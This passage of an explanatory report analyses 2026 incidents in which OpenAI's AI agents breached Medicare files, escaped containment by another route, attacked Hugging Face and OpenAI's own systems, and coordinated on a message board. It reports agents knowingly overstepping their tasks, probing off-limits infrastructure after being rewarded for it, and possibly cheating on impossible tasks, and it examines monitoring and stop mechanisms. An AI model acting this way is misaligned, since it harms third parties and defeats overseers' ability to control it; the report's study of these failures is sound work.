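Containment would not have suited the Medicare agent, which needed the internet to look up public spending. It needed narrower permissions, such as a list of allowed sites or a ban on anything beyond ordinary page requests, but these would have made it less useful for research. OpenAI's repair of 6 July also shows the risk of relying on containment. It closed the weaknesses that staff had found, but agents got out by another route within two days.

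### Was it reliability?

Many agents in the hacking test had tasks that may have been impossible. No model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model has solved. A reliable agent would have reported that it could not do the task, just as the airline's agent should report that a fare database is down instead of inventing a fare.

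AISI's figures also fit this reading, because most runs went well and a few did not. But Princeton's reliability metrics might have missed the problem, because they would count undetected cheating as success. OpenAI had also trained the main model involved in the attack to be persistent. Impossible tasks explain when the agents looked for another way, but not why they were willing to break into another company's systems.

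### Was it alignment?

OpenAI's review of its training may explain this. In some training tasks, agents were rewarded after probing off-limits infrastructure, and such probing became more common during one of the runs that produced the main model. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company regards the attack as a failure of alignment as much as of security. METR's finding that agents knew they were exceeding their tasks supports the same conclusion, as does the Medicare agent's move from one government body to the next.

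OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an outlier that needed an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. That combination may well be rare, but agents overstep their limits often enough that, by October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving misaligned agents. Across billions of runs, that is still roughly one organisation for every ten million runs or more, so testing a few thousand runs before release would probably have missed the problem.

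### Was it observation?

Alignment does not explain why OpenAI took so long to act. The assurance case for the airline's refunds divided the available time among noticing, deciding and stopping. In its own incidents, OpenAI spent the time on different steps.

| Event | Time until OpenAI noticed | Time until it acted |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach | Up to 55 days | At least 29 more days until it told Services Australia |
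| Takeover of the internal service, 26 June | About a day | Eight more days until it took the service offline |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Nine days | Same day |
| Attack on OpenAI's own systems, 19 July | Same day | More than five and a half hours after the alert |

Only the Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face were mainly failures to notice. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had an alert, knew which test had caused it and could have stopped the test, but decided not to. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, emphasizes that decision. So a good display and a working stop command, the two conditions in ISO/IEC's definition, are not enough if nobody has decided beforehand what should trigger a stop.

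OpenAI has since made that decision. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the team had received a relevant alert two weeks before the breach, so the new rule about pausing may matter more than the new monitoring.

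The stop mechanisms also had weaknesses. Responders could end the tests they had identified, but OpenAI took until 23 July to report that it had shut down all work with the affected model family, and it found another copy running on 29 July. It is now building a tool to halt a whole class of tests at once. Its report describes no agent that kept running after staff had ended its run. The incidents provide little evidence about whether agents would resist a stop command, because most of the time nobody gave one.

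Of the four readings, a failure to notice and decide best explains how far the Hugging Face attack went. If OpenAI had stopped the tests on 27 June and not resumed them until it understood the message board, its agents would probably not have attacked Hugging Face in July. Poor alignment better explains why the agents tried. Only better alignment or tighter permissions would have kept the Medicare files private, because even an alarm after ten minutes would have come too late.

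### What the public record leaves out

Nobody outside OpenAI has published an independent account of the decision on 27 June. METR's investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July and excluded the earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's systems and the company's response. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The three investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts to analyse, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

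The Australian government has also not released the full report of its review, though it accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese suggested that the reason was national security, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government had promised to examine why its own systems missed the breach. Without the report, outsiders can't tell whether those systems would catch another breach.

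Much of what is known about these incidents is public only because companies chose to disclose it. California's law would not have required OpenAI to report either breach as a loss of control, because nobody was hurt. Australia plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents quickly.
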